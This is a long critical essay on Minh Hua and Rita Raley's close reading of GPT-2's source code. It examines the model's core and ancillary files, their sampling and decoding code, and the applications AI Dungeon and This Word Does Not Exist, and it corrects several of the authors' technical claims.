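# Minh Hua and Rita Raley on reading deep learning code

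## Who Hua and Raley are and what they set out to test

Minh Hua, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Rita Raley, who works in the English department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, write together about language models, the programs behind chatbots and text generators. Their *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) is a close reading of the source code of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Humanities scholars have interpreted computer programs as cultural objects for about twenty years, but mostly programs that people wrote line by line. Much of what GPT-2 does depends on numbers that nobody wrote, and Hua and Raley wanted to know whether the same way of reading works on such a system. In a 2020 article, they had argued that it would probably reveal little.

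### Critical code studies

Hua and Raley tested a practice called critical code studies. Source code is the text that a programmer writes, in a language such as BASIC or Python, to tell a computer what to do. The editors of a special issue recall in their *Introduction* (2023) that the field began with two questions: what does source code mean, and what can readers find in it with the interpretive tools of the humanities? The founders launched their manifesto in 2006 at the Modern Language Association convention in Philadelphia, on a panel that Raley organised. Some humanities scholars in the audience asked whether the conversation belonged at a technology conference, and some computer scientists asked why English majors were reading code at all.

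The editors define the field as the interpretation of the "extra-functional significance" of source code. By "extra" they mean significance that comes from understanding how the code functions, so a critic has to work out what a program does before asking what else it might mean. Mark Marino, who wrote the manifesto, has read the code of a mobile-phone application as an argument about immigration and border politics. The field's working groups, which have met every two years since 2010, have studied Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA and the code for the Apollo Moon lander.

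Those gatherings also gave rise to the field's model study, a book that Nick Montfort and a group of co-authors wrote about a single line of BASIC. The line is also the book's title:

`10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10`

The program draws an endless maze on a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. `RND(1)` produces a random number between 0 and 1. Adding 205.5 gives a number between 205.5 and 206.5, and `CHR$` drops the fraction and returns character 205 or 206, two diagonal strokes that lean opposite ways. `GOTO 10` sends the computer back to the start of the line. A reader can hold the whole program in mind, and its symbols don't change while people argue about them.

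### Numbers that nobody wrote

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words, which the model handles as numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which "took", with the space before it, is number 1718. Given the text "the quick brown", GPT-2 returns 50,257 probabilities that add up to one, and a large share of the total presumably falls on "fox". In general, if x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token xₜ in the vocabulary.

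To produce a paragraph, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Drawing a token this way is called sampling. Hua and Raley insist on the term because people who watch GPT-2 generate text tend to say it is "writing".

GPT-2 computes the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations. The code specifies the operations, and the weights are the numbers that those operations apply to the input. For example, suppose a program multiplies its input by w. It doubles the input if w is 2 and always returns zero if w is 0, and nobody could tell which from the formula alone. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which are set by training. The program predicts the next token in a real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to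 make the right token slightly more probable. OpenAI did this with about 40 gigabytes of English text from some eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but not the weights it produces. The weights are not in the source files, so anyone who wants to run GPT-2 has to download them separately.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, so that its output comes to resemble them. It changes the model's weights but leaves the code that defines the model the same. In their 2023 article, Hua and Raley write that fine-tuning "alters" this code, which is incorrect if taken literally. The distinction is important for their project because reading the code files won't reveal what happens only in the weights.

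### The doubts of 2020

Hua and Raley had already run into this problem in "Playing with Unicorns", a 2020 article about *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that the student Nick Walton built on GPT-2. (The title refers to a generated news story about a herd of unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI used to publicize the model.) They granted that any assessment of the game would have to include its code, but they thought technical analysis would not be enough and expected a critic to learn little from the code alone.

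Their main reason was that critical code studies had developed around code that people write, whereas a language model learns its behaviour in training. In *10 PRINT*, one line of code generates many mazes, while *AI Dungeon* condenses many texts, weights and lines of code into one application. Because training involves chance, the same source code could have produced a model in any number of different states.

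They also doubted that the game would stay the same long enough for anyone to study it. Walton's team kept changing it, and in the first half of 2020 it seemed to evolve almost by the hour. Every player fed it different text. By the time Hua and Raley wrote, other programmers had made 446 copies of its repository, the published folder of its files, and some of those copies had become rival versions with their own features. Researchers also had not agreed on what it would mean to understand a neural network.

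The argument from training is a good one, but Hua and Raley mixed it with a weaker one. They contrasted ordinary programs, whose next state follows from the last, with language models, whose making involves chance. But *10 PRINT* uses a random number at every step, so the field's own exemplary study already involved chance. GPT-2 can also be made perfectly repeatable, as they conceded in a note. If the random seed (the number from which a computer derives its "random" choices) is fixed and the model always picks the most probable text, the same prompt gives the same result. They thought a critic could do a limited close reading of such a frozen copy but would "miss the forest for a tree branch". The real difference is that a few dozen characters of code determine how *10 PRINT* works, while GPT-2's behavior comes mostly from its weights.

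Hua and Raley found that neither reading the code nor scoring the model, as computer scientists do, was enough. GLUE, then the standard benchmark, tested models on nine sets of elementary language tasks, and GPT-2 did not appear on its leaderboard because it was mainly good at generating text. Generated text could be scored with measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts matches between the output and a reference text. This makes sense for a model trained to imitate Shakespeare's sonnets, since its output can be compared with the originals. It makes much less sense for a game in which one player became a dragon and ate the moon, since that story has no obvious reference text.

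Hua and Raley refused to conclude that language models are too complex to understand, calling that conclusion "an abdication of critical responsibility". They proposed play, in which people find out what a model does by trying things on it. The players of *AI Dungeon*, who had a Reddit forum of 31,000 members, were already doing this together and sharing what they found. The game's commands for undoing and rewriting the model's text made such trials easy. Hua and Raley named the activity "citizen NLP", after natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

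In mid-2019 anyone could fine-tune a version of GPT-2 in about an hour on Google's free cloud service. Following their own advice, Hua and Raley did so with the version that had 355 million parameters (here, another word for weights). They used a ready-made tool with its default settings and put their effort into the questions, which all had the same form: if we train the model on x and prompt it with y, will it produce z?

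For x they first chose gibberish, an excerpt from an online version of Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about a library whose books contain every possible combination of letters. The model produced garbage, which taught them about overfitting, the tendency of a model to match a small training set too closely. They then used the gibberish to test which would affect the output more, OpenAI's training on 40 gigabytes of mostly sensible English or their own single hour of training on nonsense. Their hour of training had the greater effect, and the model now generated nonsense even when the prompt made sense.

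They got a different result with visual poems, in which the lines form a shape on the page. Trained on examples by George Herbert, Lewis Carroll and Lorna Dee Cervantes, the model kept the look of such a poem while filling it with new words. They could not get it to write its own version of Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which they put down to a lack of data. They thought it would need a much larger collection of nonsense literature.

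Hua and Raley described these trials as "admittedly not groundbreaking". They reported no scores or comparison runs, so the trials don't show how much gibberish it takes to ruin a model or how often that happens. The gibberish trial still shows a limit on what reading code can reveal. Within an hour, a model that had generated fluent English was generating nonsense, but the code that defined it had not changed, so a critic could not have detected the difference by reading that code.

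### The case for studying the model

Other scholars had concluded that criticism should turn from code to the trained model. Their field, critical AI studies, covers humanities and social science research on machine learning, the building of programs that learn from data. McKelvey and colleagues (2024) place the sociologists Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle in this field, along with work that Raley wrote with Jennifer Rhee, so Raley has worked both in critical AI studies and on reading code.

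Hua and Raley took their challenge from *Machine Learners* (2017), a book by the media scholar Adrian Mackenzie. In a passage they quote, Mackenzie holds that "code alone cannot fully diagram how machine learners make programs". He says it would be hard to find the difference between a game console and AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, in program code. He also says that nobody can read what machine learners write in the way one reads a program, whether as a text or as a procedure, because the learning is far from uniform, stable or automatic in practice.

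Mackenzie does work closely with code. Klausner, reviewing the book for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, describes pages full of code, equations and plots. Mackenzie taught himself machine learning to write it, and used machine learning methods to analyse how the scientific literature refers to the field. His alternative to reading code is the "diagram", a term he takes from Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze and uses for an abstract description of how something operates. Klausner admired the book's depth but was frustrated that it stays so close to the inner workings of machine learning that, like the technology, it disregards where the data come from, whether breast cancer research or pictures of cats.

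Jenna Burrell's 2016 study of opacity in machine learning gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Burrell audited the code of a spam filter to see why it classified messages as it did. A simple filter might give every word a small score and add the scores up. A reader can print the scores and tell a plausible story about why "free" counts against a message. But training produced that score because it reduced errors in combination with all the other scores, not for the kind of reason a person would give. A reader who supplies such a reason is imposing, in Burrell's words, "a process of human interpretive reasoning on a mathematical process of statistical optimization". Burrell adds that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, since each of them shifts the result a little. The problem is far bigger for GPT-2 than for a spam filter.

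Roberge and Castelle built a research programme on such doubts. In *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), they ask researchers to move from studying algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures, to studying models, which they describe as "relatively inert" structures of matrices and vectors (tables and lists of numbers). They also want an "end-to-end" sociology that follows machine learning from its history through its production to its political effects. Such a study would treat code as one component among many, with no special priority.

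### The question of 2023

Hua and Raley accepted a good part of this. They agreed that systems like GPT-2 are hard to read as procedures, and said they did not want to dismiss the study of models. But they objected that people encounter a model only through a particular implementation. Programmers make design choices each time they build one, and those choices, along with the biases they carry, are not part of the model's mathematical definition. So Hua and Raley asked what critics can learn about machine learning by applying the techniques of critical code studies to the code itself, rather than to theories about it. To answer this, they separated the code that defines GPT-2 from the replaceable code around it, and spent most of their effort on the replaceable code.

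This contradicts Mackenzie less than it first appears to. His strongest claim is about what machine learners write, and the learned part of GPT-2 is in its weights, whereas Hua and Raley read what programmers wrote. Both sides can be right, and it remains an open question how much of a system's behaviour the programmers' part accounts for. Hua and Raley overstate their case when they promise to read such systems "separately from their operations and mathematical foundations". A reading that did so would fall outside critical code studies as the editors of the *Introduction* define it, because their definition requires the interpretation to grow out of how the code works.

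Hua and Raley wrote the article for a special issue of *Digital Humanities Quarterly* on critical code studies. They were responding to a challenge to try what they had been sceptical about in the same journal in 2020. GPT-2 was suitable because OpenAI had published its code, whereas the public could use its larger successor, GPT-3, only by sending requests to OpenAI's servers. They submitted a first version in September 2021 and a revision a year later, and finished the final copy in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. The article appeared in 2023, and its remarks on ChatGPT are late additions to an argument they had developed through their work on GPT-2.

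## Sorting and reading the files of GPT-2

Hua and Raley never set out their method as a procedure, but their work on GPT-2's repository has four steps. They identify the version of the code, sort its files into two classes, choose which class to read, and read a few lines from it very closely. They deal with the version last, but it makes more sense to start there, because a critic who reads individual lines needs to know when OpenAI wrote them.

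### Fixing the version

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, out of concern that people would misuse the full model. It released the medium version in May, the large one in August and the full model in November. OpenAI first reported that the smallest version had 117 million weights and the medium one 345 million. It later admitted in the repository's README, the instructions that accompany the files, that these counts were wrong, and the correct figures are 124 million and 355 million. Hua and Raley use the old figure, so their "117m" model is the one labelled "124M" in the later code.

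Hua and Raley describe what they read as an "almost-exact snapshot" of the ancillary code in the first release, but their own list of the files points to a later date. The most recent change listed, from 26 August 2019, is labelled "nucleus sampling" and affects three of the five files. Nucleus sampling draws the next token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced the method in April 2019, two months after the first release.

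Other details agree with the August date. The setting for nucleus sampling, `top_p`, appears in both snippets that Hua and Raley print, but it is missing from a June copy of one of the functions, saved by the GitHub user shubham-singh-ss. One snippet also has "124M" as its default model, a name that OpenAI adopted only after correcting its parameter count. An early README, preserved in a mirror of OpenAI's repository, mentions only one script, `main.py`, for generating text without a prompt, so the interactive program that Hua and Raley discuss at length may not have existed when the README was written.

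The file that defines the model, `model.py`, had not changed since the first commit (a recorded change to a repository). All the revisions were in the other files, including the two that Hua and Raley read. The mistake has little effect on their readings, since the loop in the June copy works the same way as the one they print. But the six months of revisions do matter for their claim that the snapshot represents "OpenAI's initial vision".

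The code needs some repair before it will run today, because the third line of `model.py` imports a part of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, that Google has since removed. Running the code also requires the weights, and Hua and Raley compare reading GPT-2 without them to excavating a machine that has no energy source. That comparison is too mild, because the weights are part of the model itself rather than its power source.

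### Sorting the five files

Hua and Raley were surprised to find no agreed way of separating the code that is specific to deep learning from the code that merely surrounds it. (Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.) They proposed one themselves. Core code defines the model and produces its predictions. Ancillary code passes requests to the model and does something with the results, and ordinary developers can replace it. GPT-2's source folder has five files:

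| File | What it does | Last change listed | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `model.py` | Defines the network and computes a score for every possible next token | First commit | Core |
| `sample.py` | Uses the scores to draw a token, then repeats | Nucleus sampling | Unclear |
| `encoder.py` | Converts text to token numbers and back | Option to keep models in a separate folder | Unclear |
| `interactive_conditional_samples.py` | Asks the user for a prompt and prints continuations | Nucleus sampling | Ancillary |
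| `generate_unconditional_samples.py` | Prints text without asking for a prompt | Nucleus sampling | Ancillary |

Hua and Raley trace core code to artificial intelligence research and the specialised hardware and libraries that developed around it, and ancillary code to web development and interface design. They think these different origins are why the two almost look like different languages.

They leave it open whether `sample.py` and `encoder.py` belong to the model, although a paragraph later they count every file except `model.py` as ancillary. The code shows why the two files are hard to place. `model.py` doesn't return probabilities. It returns a raw score for each token, and `sample.py` divides the scores by a setting called temperature before it draws a token. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

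exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program would draw the first token 73% of the time. At 0.5 it would do so 88% of the time, so the text would be more predictable. `sample.py` can also discard all but the highest scores before drawing. It therefore has a good claim to be part of what produces the prediction. But developers can replace it freely, and OpenAI itself changed it in August without touching the model.

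`encoder.py` has the opposite problem. It looks ancillary because it involves no deep learning, but a developer can't swap in a different vocabulary. The model's weights include a row of numbers for each token, and training fitted that row to the text that the token stood for. If somebody changed the dictionary so that 1718 meant " banana" instead of " took", GPT-2 would still choose 1718 wherever " took" was likely, and the program would print "banana". So the classification of both files depends on whether we ask if the code helps to produce predictions or if developers can replace it. Hua and Raley offer their distinction only as a heuristic, so this doesn't invalidate it, but "replaceable" is not a safe definition of ancillary code.

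The repository has no training code, but `model.py` still has traces of it. One comment labels the code below it "language model loss", the measure of error that training reduces, though that code computes only the scores. The file also assigns random starting values to the weights, which the two released programs immediately replace with the finished ones. Other programmers added training code in forks, which are copies of a repository that people develop separately. One fork, raylin01's *gpt-2*, credits the user nshepperd with adding `train.py`, a script for fine-tuning the model on any folder of text.

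The repository also lacks the web scraper that collected GPT-2's training texts. Hua and Raley class such scrapers as ancillary code that runs before prediction and has "its own politics". Another fork, also titled *gpt-2*, includes OpenAI's explanation of how it chose pages linked on Reddit. A link needed at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval, which OpenAI treated as a sign that people had found the page interesting. A critic could reasonably ask whose interest that measures, but would have to work from OpenAI's description rather than the scraper's code.

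### Choosing what to read

Hua and Raley compare `model.py` with `interactive_conditional_samples.py` to decide between the classes. The interactive program has some technical setup, but its main loop is only 17 lines long and somebody with a little Python can follow it. The loop reads a prompt from the user and stores it as `raw_text`. If the user enters nothing, it displays an error message and waits for new input. It then encodes the prompt as numbers, passes them to the model, decodes the model's output, prints the text and returns to the start. Most of the names are ordinary English words such as `input`, `encode`, `decode` and `print`, and a reader can more or less run the program in their head.

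Nobody can do that with `model.py`. The file is only about 170 lines long, but it consists of operations on huge tables of numbers whose values are in the weights. Hua and Raley conclude that it is better to study the mathematics than the code, and give as an example the line that computes a function called GELU. In Python the line has `tf.tanh` for tanh, `np.sqrt` for the square root and `tf.pow(x, 3)` for x³. As a formula, it is

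GELU(x) = 0.5x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

GELU is an activation function, a simple curve that a neural network applies to each number between its larger operations. Without such curves, stacking layers of multiplication would add little. The function tanh converts any number to one between −1 and 1. For x = 1, the innermost bracket is 1.044715, and multiplying by √(2/π), about 0.798, gives 0.834. The tanh of that is about 0.682, so the result is 0.5 × 1.682, or about 0.841. For x = 3 the result is 2.996, and for x = −3 it is −0.004. GELU therefore leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

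The example supports their conclusion, though perhaps not because the formula is easier to read, since the Python line is already close to a formula. But the line does not explain the number 0.044715. The exact definition of GELU is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below x. The line in `model.py` approximates this, and the constant makes the approximation fit. A reader needs the mathematics to know this, and would learn no more from another version of the code. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, for example, has the same formula and constant, written for a different library.

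Hua and Raley prefer ancillary code partly because it is closer to human language. Core code mostly reproduces mathematics, which seems to leave a critic only details to study, such as the choice of programming language or library. Scholars had also written a good deal about the core operations in the abstract, including how models learn and how they turn words into numbers, but had neglected the code around them. Their main reason is that ancillary code can turn the model's output into almost anything. GPT-2 itself only generates text, and other code makes it into a news writer or a chatbot.

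Hua and Raley also suggest that `model.py` is hard to read because it is production code, written to serve many applications, but this seems wrong. OpenAI describes the repository as "a starting point for researchers and engineers" and provides the code as is. Its engineers would have needed fast matrix operations even for research code, since the same calculations written as ordinary loops would be far too slow.

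In a footnote, Hua and Raley allow that reading core code would be "a generative exercise for future research", although they expect it to be slow and have seldom found interesting comments there. `model.py` has at least one, on a function that helps stop the model from looking ahead at later tokens. The function makes a table of ones and zeros in which the first token can draw on itself, the second on the first two, and so on. Where the table has a zero, the code subtracts ten billion from the corresponding score, which leaves the later token with practically no influence. TensorFlow already had a function for this, and the comment explains that OpenAI's engineers wrote their own because it "doesn't produce garbage on TPUs", Google's chips for machine learning. The comment records a fault in somebody else's product and suggests that the engineers had run into it while using Google's hardware,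 neither of which a reader could learn from the mathematics.

### The program that prints for ever

Hua and Raley give their closest reading to `nsamples`, a setting in `generate_unconditional_samples.py` that lets the user choose how many samples of text the program prints. The note on this setting inside the function reads, "if 0, continues to generate samples indefinately" (the spelling is OpenAI's). At 0, the program runs until the user interrupts it, the computer runs out of memory or the power fails.

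Hua and Raley see an irony in using zero as the limit for infinite output, and they think the line raises "philosophical and political questions of control". The user can choose a few settings beforehand but has no part in what follows. They sum up the interaction as "start the machine and let it run", and insist that people and machine learning systems should not interact this way. Earlier, they point out that a loop is harmless when it prints the numbers from one to ten, but more sinister when it produces disinformation or controls a weapon.

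Some of this is accurate. The program never asks for a prompt, and the model starts from a marker that separated one text from the next in its training data. The code supports a rather stronger version of Hua and Raley's point about control. The default value of `nsamples` is zero, which means no limit, yet they write that the developers provided a way to circumvent the limit, as if one normally applied. CrazyPython's *gpt-2*, an early fork, preserves the command that OpenAI gave people for trying the program, which doesn't set `nsamples`. With the default in the printed code, anyone who followed the instructions would have started an endless run.

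The irony of the zero is less telling. Programmers often use zero to mean "no limit", and the same note uses it that way for `top_k`, where zero makes the program consider every token. There is also an ordinary, practical reason for the design. OpenAI's command saved the output to a file, so somebody who wanted many samples could leave the program running and stop it when there were enough. The worries about disinformation and weapons come from what people might do with a text generator, not from anything in the line, and a critic could attach them to almost any loop.

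Hua and Raley also describe the loop incorrectly. They write that GPT-2 keeps printing "unless" the number of samples exceeds the limit or the limit is zero. The code has:

`while nsamples == 0 or generated < nsamples:`

Here `generated` is a running count of samples. The program continues if the limit is zero, which is the reverse of what Hua and Raley write, and it stops when the count reaches the limit, without having to exceed it. Their next sentence gets the effect of zero right, so this is probably a slip. There is a more interesting mistake in a footnote, which says the loop can run for ever because Python, unlike Java, sets no maximum size for a whole number. But when `nsamples` is zero, the first half of the condition is always true, so the count doesn't matter. In Java the count would eventually wrap round to a negative number, and the loop would carry on.

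Hua and Raley also don't mention a bug in the printed code. GPT-2 can generate several samples at once, in a batch, and `batch_size` sets how many. If a user asks for ten samples in batches of five, the program should print two batches. But for each sample it prints, it runs `generated += batch_size`, which adds 5 to the count instead of 1. It labels the samples 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and because 25 is more than ten, it stops after the first batch. The user gets only five samples. With batches of size b, every batch adds b² to the count but only b samples to the output, so the count is right only when b is 1, the default. The note inside the function that `batch_size` "only affects speed/memory" is therefore false.

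This bug bears directly on Hua and Raley's question of where a person's choices affect the machine and where they don't, because the program doesn't apply the limit of ten that a user sets. Hua and Raley based their interpretation on the explanatory note, which doesn't run as code. The note was out of date in another way too, because it explains every setting except `top_p`, which had been added recently.

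In the copy that shubham-singh-ss saved, the interactive program counts correctly, adding 1 for each sample, so the same settings print ten. Setting `nsamples` to zero in this program has the opposite effect from before. The program divides the number of samples by the batch size to find how many batches to run, gets zero, and prints no samples. A critic who had read only one of the two programs could easily read too much into that zero.

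Hua and Raley find that the interactive program gives people only a little more control. (They misname it `interactive_unconditional_samples.py` here, though its output is conditional on a prompt.) A user can type "the quick brown fox" and get a continuation, but GPT-2 ignores that prompt when the user types the next one. They prefer to call this input and output rather than conversation. The code supports their account, since each new prompt replaces the old one in `raw_text` and the program never adds the earlier text to it. The forgetting therefore comes from the ancillary code. The model can take in up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and a programmer could make it appear to remember by sending it the earlier exchanges along with the new prompt.

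### From 1718 to " took"

Hua and Raley finish with the step that turns the model's output into words. The program stores the output, still a list of numbers, in a variable called `out`. It then passes the list to the decoder in `encoder.py`, which looks up each number in a dictionary. In the few entries that Hua and Raley print, number 1716 is " become", 1717 is " Ed", 1718 is " took" and 1719 is " having".

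In the file, the entry for 1718 is "\u0120took". The code \u0120 stands for the character Ġ, which replaces a space. *byte_encoder.rs*, a later version of the conversion table in the programming language Rust, contains the rule for these replacements. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Bytes for ordinary visible characters stay as they are, and the rest get stand-ins, numbered in order from U+0100 in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. The space is byte 32, and all the bytes from 0 to 32 need stand-ins, so the space gets the character 32 places after U+0100. Unicode numbers are in base 16, where 32 is written as 20, so that character is U+0120. The decoder therefore turns 1718 into "Ġtook" and then into " took", with its space.

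Hua and Raley call this operation "basic and limited to dictionary queries", which is accurate for decoding. Encoding takes more work because the program has to decide where to cut the text into tokens. The dictionary lists tokens mostly in the order in which OpenAI's procedure for building the vocabulary joined common sequences of letters, regardless of meaning, so " took" falls between " Ed" and " having".

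Hua and Raley conclude from the lookup that ancillary code does the "heavy lifting" of giving meaning to the model's numbers. In a footnote they offer the analogy of a program that classifies tumours and returns 0 or 1. They say the numbers mean nothing until somebody assigns them to "benign" and "malignant", and they call the result "necessarily arbitrary". The choice is arbitrary only before training. A programmer can let 1 stand for either kind of tumour, but once the program has learned from examples labelled that way, swapping the two words would give patients the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, OpenAI could have given " took" any number before training, but afterwards it had to be 1718.

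## Following the model's output through two applications

GPT-2's own programs do little with the model's text except print it, so Hua and Raley turn to programs that other developers wrote. They look in an application's repository for the files that replace OpenAI's two ancillary programs, then follow the model's output through those files to the user.

Hua and Raley discuss two writing assistants only briefly. *Write With Transformer* is a website where GPT-2 completes the user's sentences, and TabNine brings the model into a code editor. They find both functional but unimaginative, because both tools show the user the model's text unchanged. They focus instead on *AI Dungeon* and on *This Word Does Not Exist*, a website that makes up words and defines them.

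### The code of *AI Dungeon*

Nick Walton's first version of the game, which began as a hackathon project, gave players a list of generated actions to choose from. According to *2019*, a history of the game, new text scrolled in slowly to hide the wait for the server. Hua and Raley read a later version, in which players can type any action.

The game's repository has a folder called `generator` with a near copy of OpenAI's code, without the two ancillary programs. A file called `play.py` takes their place. The folder also contains CTRL, another language model that the game's developers were trying out, so they could replace either the model or the game and keep the other.

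`play.py` prints the game's title, shows the sign ">" and waits for the player to type. It then calls two wrappers, code that encloses another program and adds to what it does. The first, `GPT2Generator`, sends the text to GPT-2 and tidies the reply. The second, `StoryManager`, stores the player's actions and the model's replies in order and joins them into a story. Unlike OpenAI's interactive program, the game can therefore send GPT-2 the earlier exchanges along with each new action, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens.

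`GPT2Generator` cuts unfinished sentences from the end of the model's text, which are common because sampling stops after a set number of tokens. It also puts the text into the second person, moves full stops outside quotation marks and filters out certain words. Hua and Raley say that these changes bring the output more into line with "contemporary linguistic protocols" and the conventions of text adventures. The rule about full stops doesn't fit that description very well, because American publishers normally put them inside quotation marks, and Walton wrote the code as a student in Utah.

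Hua and Raley mention that Walton fine-tuned GPT-2 on choose-your-own-adventure stories, but they focus mostly on `play.py`. The game's README, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, suggests that fine-tuning shaped much of the game's behavior. The developers first stored each adventure as a tree, in which every action led to a result and then to further actions. They then turned the trees into one very long text file. A typical story opens with "You are a survivor living in some place" and then alternates between actions, on lines that start with ">", and their results.

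The model could therefore learn from the file to write in the second person and to follow an action with its result. Hua and Raley correctly treat the ">" in `play.py` as the traditional sign that a text adventure is waiting for input, but it also marks the player's actions in the training text. Someone who read only `play.py` would overestimate how much its code does to make GPT-2 behave like a game. Comparing the fine-tuned model with ordinary GPT-2 inside the same game would show how much the code and the fine-tuning each contribute, but Hua and Raley did not try this.

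### "Remember", "revert" and "alter"

Hua and Raley are most interested in three commands that let players control the story. "Remember" adds information that the game sends to the model at every step, "revert" goes back to an earlier point, and "alter" lets the player rewrite what the model has generated. They call these commands examples of "true collaboration" between people and deep learning models.

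The code is very simple. Fewer than 90 lines of `play.py` work out which command the player has typed, using conditions such as:

`elif command == "revert":`

Hua and Raley explain that reverting a step only means reducing an index, the number marking the current position in the stored story. If the story has reached step 7, for example, the program changes the 7 to a 6, and the player can repeat the command to go back further. This is enough because GPT-2 keeps no record of the game and works only from the text it receives. Once step 7 is missing from that text, nothing in the model needs undoing.

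"Remember" depends on the same fact. If a player tells the game that the king is dead, the code includes this with every later request. GPT-2 has not learned anything about the king, since its weights stay the same, so Hua and Raley rightly put "memory" in quotation marks. The information also takes up some of the 1,024 tokens. The game's later system is more selective. According to AI Dungeon's help page *What are Adventures?*, it sends a "World Info" entry only if one of its keywords has come up in the last few sentences. An entry about a dragon would take up no room until somebody mentioned the dragon.

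"Alter" gives the player the most power, because the model processes the rewritten text exactly as it does its own. In their 2020 article, Hua and Raley changed one pronoun, and the model continued with a female inventor. One would expect this, since the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and "she" makes later words about a woman more probable. Sampling is random, though, so measuring the strength of the effect would take many continuations with each pronoun.

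Hua and Raley contrast "alter" with asking for a new prediction from scratch, "as if no lessons had been learned". But the model doesn't learn from the edit either. A player who corrects the inventor's sex in one game will have to correct it again in the next, and the correction affects the current story only while the model's input still includes the altered text or something that follows from it.

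AI Dungeon no longer uses GPT-2, but it still has these commands. Its current help pages describe an Erase button that removes the last action and a way to edit the model's text by clicking on it. Players can also ask for several versions of a reply and choose between them. The developers kept these controls when they changed the model, which is good evidence for Hua and Raley's view that ancillary code deserves study in its own right.

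Hua and Raley also argue that such simple code makes it easy for people who are not machine learning specialists to work with language models. In a footnote, they connect this with Python, whose creator based it on a language for intelligent computer users who were not programmers. They are right about the programming, since anyone with a little Python could have written "revert", but few amateurs could have paid to run such a popular game. Within three days of its release in December 2019, the charges for data that players downloaded had reached $50,000, and the university laboratory that was paying had to shut the game down.

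### The profanity list

Developers who built on GPT-2 had to decide for themselves what output was acceptable. *AI Dungeon* used a list of 114 profane words. Unless the player turned censorship off, a function called `remove_profanity` replaced any of these words in the output with asterisks.

The function relied on a ready-made module by the programmer Areeb Beigh. In Beigh's example in *profanityfilter 2.1.0*, a user has added "orange" to the list of forbidden words, and the filter replaces it with six asterisks, one for each letter. Readers can often guess a hidden word from its length and the rest of the sentence. The filter also ignores meaning, so it would let through a politely worded description of torture.

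Hua and Raley call the list subjective and the filter blunt, but they do not mention what happens to the asterisks. In their account, `StoryManager` is built on top of `GPT2Generator`, which contains the filter. If `StoryManager` stores the text it receives from `GPT2Generator`, the asterisks become part of the story and go back to GPT-2 at the next step. The model would then be predicting what follows a row of asterisks, and might well produce more of them.

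Hua and Raley's evidence that the list is arbitrary is a single word, "goddamned", and the two versions of their article differ on whether the list includes it. They cite its "absence" in the preprint and its "presence" in the journal version. The journal version came later, so "presence" is probably a correction, though only the list itself could confirm that. The change is awkward for their argument, because the list would look careless without the word and prudish with it. If they can reach the same conclusion either way, it can't depend much on whether the word is there. Better evidence is that somebody had to choose 114 words, and another developer would have chosen differently.

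Filtering a model's output by word is difficult. One approach is to lower the scores of unwanted tokens before the program draws the next one, but the help pages for AI Dungeon explain why this works badly. If the program penalises "car", a capitalised "Car" with a space could still get through because it may be a separate token, while "cartoon" and "scar" could also become less likely. Beigh's filter avoids this problem because it works on the finished text.

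The game later moved away from asterisks. The developers of AI Dungeon now have the system generate several replies to each input, so that if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. Their stated aim has also changed from removing swear words to blocking content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. Both decisions are in the code around the model, where Hua and Raley recommend looking.

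### Making a dictionary entry

Thomas Dimson, a former engineering director at Instagram, created *This Word Does Not Exist*. He told the technology site Digital Trends in 2020 that he had been using a program to think of names for a company, and then started making up words of every kind. Hua and Raley trace the site's code from the collection of training texts to the finished entry. This is the closest they come to reading the code that trains a model.

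They start with `urban_dictionary_scraper.py`, which collects entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. The scraper finds the definition on each page by looking for an element labelled "meaning". It creates a record with ten fields, including the word, its meaning, examples, the author's name and the votes for and against the entry. Another file, `train.py`, turns dictionary entries into training text, with special markers where the word, part of speech, definition and example begin. Fine-tuning on thousands of these entries teaches GPT-2 to produce the markers along with the words.

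Dimson explains how this produces a definition on Product Hunt's page *This Word Does Not Exist*, where he answers users' questions. The model learns which sequences are probable, so after the starting marker and the letters "wor", it gives "d" a high probability. The program then draws one token after another in the usual way. After the marker for a definition, the most probable continuations are phrases that sound like definitions, ideally ones that suit the word.

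Hua and Raley's main example is "cochiadiography". Without its markers, the model's output was:

| Part of the entry | Generated text |
| --- | --- |
| Word | cochiadiography |
| Part of speech | noun |
| Definition | art and literature relating to these matters. |
| Example | A sentence about students finding mistakes, ending in "someCochiadiography" |

After the example came an end marker and a long row of padding, which brings shorter entries up to a standard length. The code in `datasets.py` compares this output, still a single piece of text, with a pattern that describes the expected order of markers. If the text fits, a function called `group` returns the four parts separately, and the program saves each one under its own name. (Hua and Raley describe `group` as another pattern-matching function, but in Python it only retrieves what the first match found.) The pattern checks only the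 form of the entry, so it makes no difference that "These matters" refers to nothing or that the example is missing a space.

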